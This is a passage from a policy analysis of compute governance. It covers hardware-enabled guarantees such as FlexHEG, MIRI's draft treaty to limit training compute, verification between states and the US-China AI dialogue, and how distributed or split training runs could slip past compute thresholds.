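Enforcing a limit on one model requires tracking its training across chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, in which a small monitoring processor, the guarantee processor, would do this from inside a sealed case it shares with the AI chip.

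An earlier proposal, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), required that the owner have no practical way to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without replacing the hardware.

The guarantee processor would store a secret key, the rules and a record of the work done. It would block any operation that broke a rule. If someone opened the case, a separate system could erase the keys and destroy the chip. The government or manufacturer that set up the system could let the chip's owner, a regulator or a group of countries change the rules.

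#### Following one model across many chips

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain how to count the operations. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each result carried only a running total, chip A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice.

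Petrie and Aarne therefore propose keeping a separate count for every chip that contributed. Chip A's log would show 2,000 operations for chip A and 1,000 for chip B, for the correct total of 3,000. Each chip would send its log along with its results. The receiving chip would add any new contributors to its own log and, for those already listed, keep the higher count. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the data such chips normally exchange.

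When a model's total training compute reached 10^26 operations, the guarantee processors could block further training. Inference on the same chips wouldn't count toward the limit unless its results were used in that training.

A developer might try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it back as if it were new data. To counter this, an auditor could inspect data from outside the cluster, or the system could delay when that data can be used. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10^27 would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. The delay would slow the developer but wouldn't enforce a permanent limit.

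The count also differs from the European Commission's. It includes repeated forward passes, so a limit based on it could stop a run too early. It could also be too low, because it may miss work that the Commission counts but whose results a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate training examples. A rule that stopped a run automatically would have to settle these differences in advance.

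#### Building it

Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the guarantee processor on the network card, which connects a server's chips to the rest of the cluster. Data center companies can replace this card without redesigning the AI chip, but they would still need considerable help from the companies that make and run the equipment.

The guarantee processors would also encrypt the data passing between chips. Petrie and Aarne calculate that encrypting everything sent over an H100's fast links would take about 3 percent of the chip's computing power. But Ansari notes that nobody has published the overhead of passing all of a chip's data through a guarantee processor.

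The proposed project would cost $10 million to $100 million. If the parts were easy to fit to existing hardware, the first systems could be in use within two to four years. Building the design into new chips would take one to four years, and those chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace old ones in leading AI development. The only working prototype the proposal mentions measures a chip's power use.

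### How the designs compare

| Design | What it limits | Can it be fitted to chips already sold? | Cost and development time | Tamper resistance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing in firmware | Time in use; operations if the chip has a secure counter | Yes, if owners install the update | Regular renewals; within a year | Enough to make altering thousands of chips impractical |
| Embedded off-switches | A usage allowance for each chip | No | Half a percent of the H100's transistors; several years | High, because the owner can reach the whole chip surface |
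| Fixed sets and bandwidth caps | Cluster speed | Perhaps, through network equipment | About 3 percent of computing power if fast links are encrypted; no detailed schedule | High, because a few altered devices could link pods |
| FlexHEG | Operations used to train each model | Perhaps, through a new network card | About 3 percent for encryption; two to eight years | Highest, including a case that responds to tampering |

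The costs and times in the table are estimates and calculations, not results from tests of complete systems. Some of the parts are already in commercial use. The H100 checks its firmware's signature, and Intel sells licenses that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. Intel's licenses show that digital licenses can control a chip's functions, but not that they can stop an owner determined to get around them.

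### How much tampering a chip must resist

Hardware that only reveals tampering may be enough for a report on past training, but not for a limit on future training. Petrie and Aarne argue that the chip must respond to tampering by disabling itself before the owner can remove the limit.

How secure the mechanism has to be depends on who owns the chip. Aarne, Fist and Withers distinguish between owners who would spend little on an attack and fear discovery, owners who would spend heavily but want to keep the attack secret, and owners who don't care who finds out. A cloud company trying to keep its license might belong to the first group, while a government that had decided to break an agreement could belong to the last.

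Petrie worries most about attacks that are easy to repeat on many chips. If altering one chip took a technician a full day, altering 32,500 would take about 130 working years. A firmware flaw could be much worse, because the owner might exploit it on every chip at once. Even after the manufacturer fixed the flaw, an owner could keep exploiting it by not installing the update.

Sealed cases exist for smaller security devices. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under the US government's security standard and knew of no public break of any of them. But they think governments could probably defeat the best current cases, and don't know what it would cost per device.

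An AI chip is also harder to enclose. Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the case has to let in cooling air or liquid without letting in tools. A case around a whole server would be easier to build, but technicians couldn't open it to replace one broken chip.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see the design's most distinctive advantages in agreements between countries. Those agreements would also face the attackers with the most money and skill. Petrie's firmware design would be easier to justify for companies under one government's laws, where inspections and penalties could back it up.

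### The back-door dispute

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to access or control them.

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches. He argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a US government project from the 1990s that gave officials a way to read encrypted communications. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned it. He rejected a comparison with software that finds or wipes a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to use it.

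Offline licensing avoids part of this problem because the chip stops by itself when its allowance runs out, so it doesn't need to accept remote commands. Petrie and colleagues argue that this is also the only reliable kind of off-switch, since an owner could block a remote stop signal. In FlexHEG, the system that destroys a chip after tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

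This wouldn't reassure a buyer who objects to foreign control. A regulator in Washington could still stop a data center in another country by refusing to renew its licenses. If a chip had to confirm its location before it worked, whoever runs the location servers would have similar power.

The regulator's private key would be an obvious target, because anyone who stole it could create valid licenses for any chip. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. A thief would then need several keys, but a few regulators acting together could block a license.

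Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the guarantee processor's design so that anyone could look for back doors. Buyers would also need to know that the manufacturer had followed the published design. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that no single technique protects well enough against changes made during design and manufacture, and recommends combining several.

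#### Would buyers go elsewhere?

Foreign companies might choose a slower chip over one that another government can stop from working. CNAS argued in January 2024 that broad export controls already risked pushing supply chains away from the United States. It presented controls built into chips as a potentially more precise alternative.

In December 2024, a further report from CNAS (2024) proposed rewarding manufacturers that added approved security features by exempting their chips with those features from new export restrictions. This would be most attractive to buyers who otherwise couldn't get the chips, since buyers who can already import them freely would gain little from accepting a license that might later expire.

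#### Limiting the regulator's power

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling chips would have "significant potential for abuse". A regulator could refuse a company a license for reasons unrelated to training compute. A fixed rule that applied to every chip would leave less room for this. For example, the rule might require all developers to get approval only for training runs above 10^26 operations.

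They also suggest requiring several countries to approve each change to the rules. Alternatively, owners could commit their own chips to a limit for a fixed period, during which even they couldn't remove it. Ansari doubts that many governments would accept remote control by one country, and he found that nobody had worked out in detail how several countries could share it.

Another safeguard would be to guarantee owners a basic level of use that no regulator could take away. If the guarantee covered clusters of up to 100 H100s, even the fastest 8-bit training would take more than a year and a half to reach 10^25 operations. The chips would have to check that each cluster was that small and had only a slow connection to the outside. If an owner found a way to link many such clusters, the regulator couldn't force the owner to install a fix, because the guarantee would protect the old rules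 too.

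## Applying compute limits between states

A regulator that suspects a company of hiding a training run can demand its records, fine it or order its cloud provider to cut it off, but it has no such powers over another government. No court can make China open a data center to American inspectors, or make the United States open one to Chinese inspectors. The suspected government may own the data center, employ the developers and control the power meter, which would leave inspectors without an independent operator's records to check the government's claims against. A government can also spend far more than a company on breaking into tamper-resistant hardware or building a secret site.

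Even a government that means to keep its promises may refuse inspections, because inspectors who count its chips could learn what its military does with them, and a list of its data centers could help an enemy plan an attack. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN's independent Scientific Advisory Board, calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff".

### Two limits in one treaty

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. They borrowed principles from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

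A more detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers fear that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. Their draft sets three limits on training:

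- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.
- Any training run above 10^22 operations needs approval in advance.

The 10^24 FLOP ceiling is a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American ones. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones above the ceiling. Arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, for example, made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

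Governments would have to declare any cluster with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100 chips, and put it under monitoring. Chips would count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have a fast connection to each other or work on the same job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

The two limits are fairly consistent. With 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, or 5 × 10^23 in a year, which is half the ceiling. Even at full utilization, they would need a year to reach it.

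| Limit in the MIRI draft | Operations | Time for 16 H100s (8-bit, 50% utilization) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval needed | 10^22 | 7 days |
| Ceiling for further training | 10^23 | 73 days |
| Ceiling for new models | 10^24 | 2 years |

The limit on further training is much easier to break. The owner of an undeclared cluster could download a published model and exceed that limit in under three months.

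Several owners could also combine their clusters. Two clusters of 16 H100s each could reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations in a year, and ten could reach it in 73 days. This would be illegal because the draft treats clusters that work together as one, but someone would have to detect it. Newer chips can do 4-bit arithmetic. If developers could train whole models at that precision, a cluster with the same total processing performance (TPP) as 16 H100s could reach the ceiling in one year instead of two.

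Al Ramiah and colleagues, who proposed the "pause button" for large training runs, don't choose specific limits, but they mention a ceiling of 10^25 operations and a cluster size of 10^20 FLOP/s as figures that regulatory proposals often use. These two limits would work poorly together in a treaty, because a cluster just below 10^20 FLOP/s could reach 10^25 operations in less than three days at 40 percent utilization. To keep undeclared clusters from reaching that ceiling within a year, governments would have to declare any cluster of more than about 800 H100s running 16-bit arithmetic, which is less than a hundredth of the 10^20 FLOP/s threshold.

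Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their system to taxation, in which a government writes the tax code, withholds money from wages and audits people afterwards. But a tax office can rely on courts and police. Under a treaty, each government would have to do the checking itself or trust a body that its rival also helps to control.

### Declaring chips and inspecting them

Governments would carry out the MIRI draft in four steps:

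1. **Declare.** Within 120 days, each government gives the treaty's technical body a register of its clusters, including the location, type, number and connections of the chips. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
2. **Consolidate.** Large data centers stay where they are and keep their owners. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.
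3. **Track.** A government gives 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips, and the technical body must approve the move. Broken chips count as working ones until the body certifies their destruction. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data center.
4. **Monitor.** Inspectors check continuously what the chips are doing. They can use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work. If they can't tell whether a site is following the rules, its chips must be switched off.

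A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would have to show the technical body all its training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing.

This is far more intrusive than the EU and American laws, under which developers calculate their own totals. Scher and colleagues rely on inspectors because they don't trust today's chips to be secure against a government. They think reliable on-chip monitoring would take two to five years to develop, and longer to reach enough chips.

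Ansari points out that the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. Experts disagree about whether hardware could ever let governments check each other's compliance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

A treaty could make up for weak verification methods by combining several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification, some on the chip, some in separate equipment and some that rely on people. The methods it considers include network taps, analog sensors and whistleblower programs. A government that had secretly defeated the meter on its chips would then also have to evade a sensor outside them and keep its engineers from reporting the violation.

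The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests adding tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors to existing hardware. These would reveal how much energy the chips use and how they communicate, but not the details of the computation. For the most sensitive work, rival governments could build and guard a neutral data center together.

Compute limits are hardest to apply to military and intelligence data centers. The MIRI draft would allow fewer foreign inspectors at these sites and use more automated checks instead. Governments might then be more willing to sign, but they would also know that these sites were the place to hide a prohibited training run.

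### Looking for undeclared sites

The register covers only what a government chooses to declare, so rival governments would also search for hidden clusters. The table gives the schedule Scher and colleagues propose, along with the methods they consider very useful for checking another country's declaration.

| Cluster size | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Deadline for registering it | Very useful methods |
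|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, power data, inspections, sales records, whistleblowers |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | Day 1 | The same, plus black-market monitoring |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | Day 10 | Inspections, sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 100 H100s | 117 days | Day 100 | The same |
| 16 H100s | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

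For most cluster sizes, the deadline falls just before a cluster could reach the compute ceiling, but the largest clusters could pass it in an afternoon, before their deadline. The schedule also conflicts with the treaty text, which requires governments to register every covered cluster within 120 days. The schedule evidently allows for a much longer search for the smallest clusters.

Satellites can find large data centers by their electrical substations and the heat they give off. A government could hide one inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter and investigating desalination plants.

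These methods work badly for small sites. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the ceiling in 12 days. It draws about 1.6 megawatts, including cooling and other overheads, which wouldn't stand out at an ordinary factory.

To find sites like this, investigators would have to trace the chips or talk to people. Chipmakers and server companies keep sales records, and even a secret government program probably bought its chips from one of them. Smuggled chips are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, but don't explain how they got this range. The lower figure would be enough for more than 6,000 clusters of 16 chips.

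A data center also needs builders, cooling technicians and operators, any of whom might reveal a secret project. The draft forbids governments from punishing whistleblowers and requires them to offer asylum to those who flee. A government running a secret project would probably ignore the ban on punishment, so the promise of asylum matters more.

Such small clusters matter because the ceiling is low. If governments set it at 10^26 operations, a cluster would need 1,600 H100s, rather than 16, to reach it in two years, so inspectors would have far fewer sites to look for. But developers could train models with a hundred times as much compute, which Scher and colleagues consider too dangerous.

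#### Who can order an inspection

If a government suspects a hidden site, it can ask for a "challenge inspection" at short notice. Once the treaty's executive council approves, the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

The council's unanimity rule is a serious weakness. The council could order an inspection only if all its members agreed, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Convention's Executive Council vote against it.

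Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to also rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies. If one country refused access to a site, the other would have some evidence, but not proof, that the site contained chips.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Supporters of AI treaties often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. This is good evidence that governments will accept long-term foreign monitoring of valuable sites.

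Few companies can make advanced AI chips, just as few organizations can enrich uranium, so inspectors can watch the places where production starts. Nuclear inspections also offer a model for Taiwan, the home of TSMC. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

Ansari also models his preference for hardware that reveals tampering on the IAEA's standard of security.

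The nuclear comparison is weaker for what inspectors look for. They can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is, and forbidden enrichment can leave traces at a site. But a chip looks the same before and after a forbidden training run, so an AI inspector has to know what the chip did as well as where it is. A government could also copy a trained model and hide it on a few disks, while every nuclear weapon needs its own supply of rare material.

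The NPT places its main inspection duties on countries without nuclear weapons and lets the five recognized nuclear powers keep theirs, whereas an AI treaty along MIRI's lines would have to inspect the two countries leading in AI. The agreements that let the United States and the Soviet Union check each other's missiles are a closer precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years. But missiles are large and slow to build, and counting them is much easier than checking what a million chips are doing.

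A country that leaves a nuclear treaty usually needs time to produce material and build a weapon, but one that left an AI treaty might already have everything it needed for a large training run. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month.

The MIRI draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving and to surrender or disable its covered chips. A government determined to break the treaty might do neither, a danger Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Destroying the world's AI chips and shutting down the factories that make them might extend the warning time to a decade or more, but they don't think the extra time is clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI.

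Nuclear treaties have also failed in some cases. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, while North Korea left it and tested a weapon in 2006. Most people still count the treaty as a success because it kept the number of nuclear powers low. Scher and colleagues would want a stricter standard for AI, because they believe that a single country building superintelligent AI could be fatal for everyone.

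### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement matters most, have begun to talk about AI, but their aims are much more modest than a compute limit. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". A Chinese scholar suggested discussing American chip exports in separate meetings to create a better atmosphere. That might help the talks, but it would leave out the hardware that any compute limit depends on.

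After a second summit in Washington in September, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese announcement kept the term AI. The next exchange was due in November 2026.

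Neither quoted passage mentions training compute limits, chip registers or inspections. The two governments agreed to exchange views and warnings when they announced the dialogue, but this did not commit them to compute verification.

Even the incident channel was unfinished. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the channel had no start date and the governments hadn't settled which incidents would count or what they would share.

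In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. A compute agreement would also have to start with domestic reporting. The United States could hardly give China a reliable register of its large clusters without first requiring their owners to report them, and it has had no general requirement to do so since Trump revoked Executive Order 14110.

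Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the United States and China can agree on. He argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. That gives China little reason to accept a limit that might preserve the US lead, which the United States in turn has little reason to give up.

Scher and colleagues concede that neither government has the political will for their treaty. They outline a slower route that starts with joint declarations and secure communication channels. The two governments would then confidentially disclose where their data centers are and how much computing power they have, and announce large training runs in advance. Binding limits would come only after that. The September agreement fits the early steps, but it doesn't commit either side to the rest.

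### The case against a treaty

The strongest military objection to the treaty is that it would make each country's AI industry easier to destroy. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because fear of losing its data centers would discourage a government from cheating. Their draft would allow cyberattacks and military strikes on sites that threatened to produce superintelligent AI, including sites in countries that never signed. A defense ministry could reasonably see this provision as a reason not to join.

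It would also make false alarms much more dangerous. If a power reading wrongly suggested a secret training run in a nuclear-armed country, the other side might have only days to decide what it meant. The draft allows force only as a last resort, after sanctions and other measures. But it makes exceptions for emergencies, and the council would review an attack only after it had begun.

Other countries might object to the power the treaty would give the United States and China. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions, and countries outside the treaty would find it hard to buy any AI chips. The council could admit more members only if its existing members agreed.

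People inside the member countries would also lose some freedom. Scher and colleagues want to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, because such research would make the compute ceiling less protective each year. Officials could interview AI researchers and monitor their employment. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but reply that superintelligent AI would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of ten people or fewer. That reply is persuasive only to someone who thinks such AI is likely and fairly near. Anyone who doubts this would see the treaty as accepting definite harms to prevent a speculative one.

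Another risk is that only honest countries would obey the treaty. A government that hid 1,000 H100s and ran them for a year with 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization could train a model with about 3 × 10^25 operations, 30 times the ceiling, while its rivals kept to 10^24. Supporters can answer that this is still less than a third of the American state thresholds, which companies were free to exceed before the treaty. Whether cheating on that scale would be disastrous or tolerable depends on what a model trained with that much compute could do.

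## When hardware stops being a guide to training compute

A regulator who starts from the hardware has to infer from the chips how many operations were used in training, and then infer from that number what the model can do and how much harm it could cause. The first inference fails if a developer trains on chips that the regulator can't see or add up, and a better registry, meter or reporting rule may fix this. The second fails if a developer gets the same ability from a tenth of the operations. Even a perfect meter on every chip wouldn't fix that, because it would only measure the smaller number of operations.

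### Training across many sites

Most hardware checks are easiest when a large training run takes place in one building. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that several AI laboratories already train across more than one data center, because permits and electricity for a single huge site are hard to get. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* how a 10-gigawatt run could be spread over about a dozen sites and thousands of kilometers. It expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they try this.

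Sites of that size are easy to see, and their power use would alert a regulator. The regulator could still undercount the training compute, since no single site performs the whole run. Rules can prevent this by adding up the sites that work on one job, as BIS does for linked data centers in its November 2026 rule. This adds little work, because the operator only has to report which of its sites work together.

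Training over the ordinary internet is harder to deal with. Home connections are far too slow for chips to exchange results after every step, as they do in a cluster. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model alone for many steps, then sends out a compressed summary of how its weights have changed. The sites combine these summaries before continuing.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public run of this kind. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s could join, and a program scored each contribution before accepting it. Sites compressed their results more than 146-fold and exchanged them every 30 steps. The finished model roughly matches Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023. It scored higher on a broad knowledge test (67.1 percent against 65.6) but lower on a test of common-sense reasoning (80.6 against 84.3).

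Two later runs in 2026 used less compute. *Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a model trained over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. The run was 63 percent as efficient as a centralized H100 run. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz calls the model of that name the largest distributed pretraining run over the open internet, but it is the largest only by parameter count, at 100 billion. Its developer, Macrocosmos, stopped training after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because it only wanted to test the system.

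The table estimates each run's training compute as six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters and tokens | Operations | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% | 0.48% | Lidin and colleagues |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion, 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.9% | 0.29% | Lidin and colleagues |
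| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion, 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% | 0.06% | Lidin and colleagues |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion, 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.26% | 0.026% | *Agora* |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion, 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 0.007% | 0.0007% | Cruz |

According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the compute used in decentralized training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the leading models. The decentralized runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the leading runs. Epoch AI thinks much larger decentralized runs are technically feasible but doubts that their organizers can gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

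Legal thresholds are fixed, however, so runs like these could reach them much sooner than they reach the frontier. If training compute grew 20-fold a year, a successor to Covenant-72B would pass 10^25 operations in about March 2027 and 10^26 around the end of that year. The trend may already have slowed, since neither of the later runs in the table was larger. Epoch AI also looks at Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak speed, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to pass the EU threshold but not the American ones.

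Public training runs are easy to notice because their organizers recruit participants and publish the results. The organizers are known companies, so a regulator can also ask them for the total compute used.

#### Could a developer hide such a run?

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated a well-funded developer that spreads a secret training run over many small sites. Each site has at most the computing speed of 16 H100s, the registration limit in the draft treaty from MIRI, where Rahman works. The sites have ordinary internet connections, and the developer has about two years.

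Rahman concludes that such a developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for 10^24 operations, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. The 10^26 run would take more than 75,000 H100s at over 4,700 sites, whereas a single cluster of 32,500 could complete it in 90 days.

The models would be worse than you'd expect from those totals, because the copies diverge between exchanges and a small site can't hold a model of the best size for that much training. Rahman estimates that the $31 million run would produce a model about as good as one trained efficiently in a single cluster with 6.4 × 10^24 operations. For the $3.8 billion run, the equivalent is 2.1 × 10^25. Both figures are below the thresholds the developer is trying to evade, so it could train equally good models openly without crossing them.

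Rahman considers this quality measure too harsh, because developers often choose small models trained on a lot of data, which are cheaper to run. The simulated setups were also chosen for low cost rather than quality. Even so, the finding is much more worrying for MIRI's treaty than for current law. The adjusted figure, 1.3 × 10^24, is still above the treaty's ceiling of 10^24, whereas the EU and American state thresholds have no cluster register for a developer to avoid.

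The cost estimates also assume that the developer can wait two years. Rahman says the conclusion holds for six-month runs, but the cheapest setups only just reach their targets in the full two years. A six-month run would need at least four times as much hardware, or more than $120 million worth for the EU threshold.

The simulator's efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion parameters. Rahman extrapolates them to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The exact numbers are therefore very uncertain beyond 10^26, though Rahman regards the basic finding as robust.

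#### What would reveal it

| Measure | Effect on private developers | Effect on states | Burden on others | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
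| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Rahman rates a chip registry as working well for distributed training, because a distributed run needs more chips than a run on a single cluster. But a developer could combine registered chips with older ones that nobody tracks.

Whistleblowers are also a greater threat to a distributed run, because thousands of sites need many more workers than one data center. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. According to Rahman, the Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards for reporting chip export violations. Rahman would extend such rewards to reports of unauthorized training runs.

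The proposed memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, would restrict the size of the model each unregistered site could hold. Rahman estimates that a secret developer would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and that passing 10^25 operations would cost about 50 percent more. Rahman describes MIRI's draft as limiting only speed, but the version discussed earlier also covers memory, so Scher and colleagues may have revised it.

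Investigators could also trace payments. Hardware purchases in the hundreds of millions of dollars leave records with banks and suppliers, and a company that bought chips but declared no matching data center would have to explain where the chips went. Tracing payments is easiest with private companies in market economies and much harder with a foreign government.

### Runs divided among providers or companies

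A developer can also cross a threshold without any one cloud company knowing. Suppose it rents 12,000 H100s from each of three companies for 90 days. Each company bills about 26 million chip-hours, enough for at most 9.2 × 10^25 operations of 16-bit training. All three could truthfully report that the training on their chips stayed below 10^26 operations. But the 36,000 chips together, at 40 percent utilization, would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

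The developer may have divided the work for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips at any one company. California's count covers the whole model, so dividing the run doesn't lower the legal total. But only the developer has all the records. An auditor with access to its accounts would notice that it had paid for far more computing than its declared total required.

A regulator without that access could require cloud companies to report each large customer's chip-hours and ultimate parent company. It would then add up the reports for each corporate group, so that a company couldn't lower its total by renting through subsidiaries. BIS already grouped buyers by their parent companies under the Diffusion Rule.

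The reporting limit would have to be far below the training threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that SB 1047's customer checks would have applied only above a compute threshold. Those checks might have missed all three rentals.

Suppose cloud companies instead reported every customer that used more than a million H100-hours. At 40 percent utilization, a developer would have to divide a 10^26 FLOP run among about 70 companies to stay below the limit at each one. But the rule would also cover ordinary businesses. At $2 per chip-hour, any customer that spent more than $2 million would be reported, even if it never trained a model.

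Shared reporting is less useful when unrelated developers build on each other's work. One company might train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and publish the weights, and another might train it further with 6 × 10^25 more. Under California's counting rule, the second company has apparently crossed the threshold, but it may not know how much compute the first company used. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, expects such totals to become harder to track as developers share models at different stages of training. Publishing a compute figure with the weights would solve much of this problem and take little effort, but state transparency reports don't have to include one.

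### Chips outside the rules

US export controls give the government little power over chips that Chinese companies make and use in China, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C. Rahman lists the 910C's 16-bit speed as about 600 trillion operations per second, roughly 60 percent of the H100's, and its price as $26,000, compared with $25,000 for the H100.

At 40 percent utilization, about 53,600 of these chips would reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. That many chips would fill about 140 of Huawei's 384-chip systems and would cost about $1.4 billion on their own, compared with $0.8 billion for the H100s needed for the same run. Avoiding American chips is therefore not a technical barrier to crossing the threshold, although a Chinese developer might not be able to obtain that many chips or keep them running at that utilization.

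A data center full of Ascend chips would still need a lot of power, and satellite images could reveal it as easily as any other. A regulator might also notice a Chinese developer publishing a stronger model than one would expect from its known American chips, though better algorithms could be the reason.

The United States can't require Huawei to add a location check, a meter or a license to its chips. China could require them itself, or the two governments could agree to declare all large clusters regardless of who made the chips, as MIRI's draft proposes. Either would need China's cooperation, which American export controls don't. The EU's training threshold applies regardless of who made the chips, so if a Chinese company offers its model in Europe, the European Commission can ask for the training records.

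Hardware below the per-chip export limit leaves a similar gap. A developer needs many more of these chips, such as the 217,000 H20s calculated earlier, but the export controls don't count them. Consumer graphics cards are an extreme case. At the rate of the Pluralis-8B run, reaching 10^25 operations in 40 days would take about 130,000 contributed machines. Registering every graphics card would burden millions of gamers. It makes more sense to count a cluster's total computing power, whatever chips it contains, although this would still miss machines scattered among their owners' homes.

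### When the same operations buy more

Better hardware controls could narrow all of those gaps, but they would not help if training compute became a poor guide to a model's abilities, even if the regulator knew the exact amount used.

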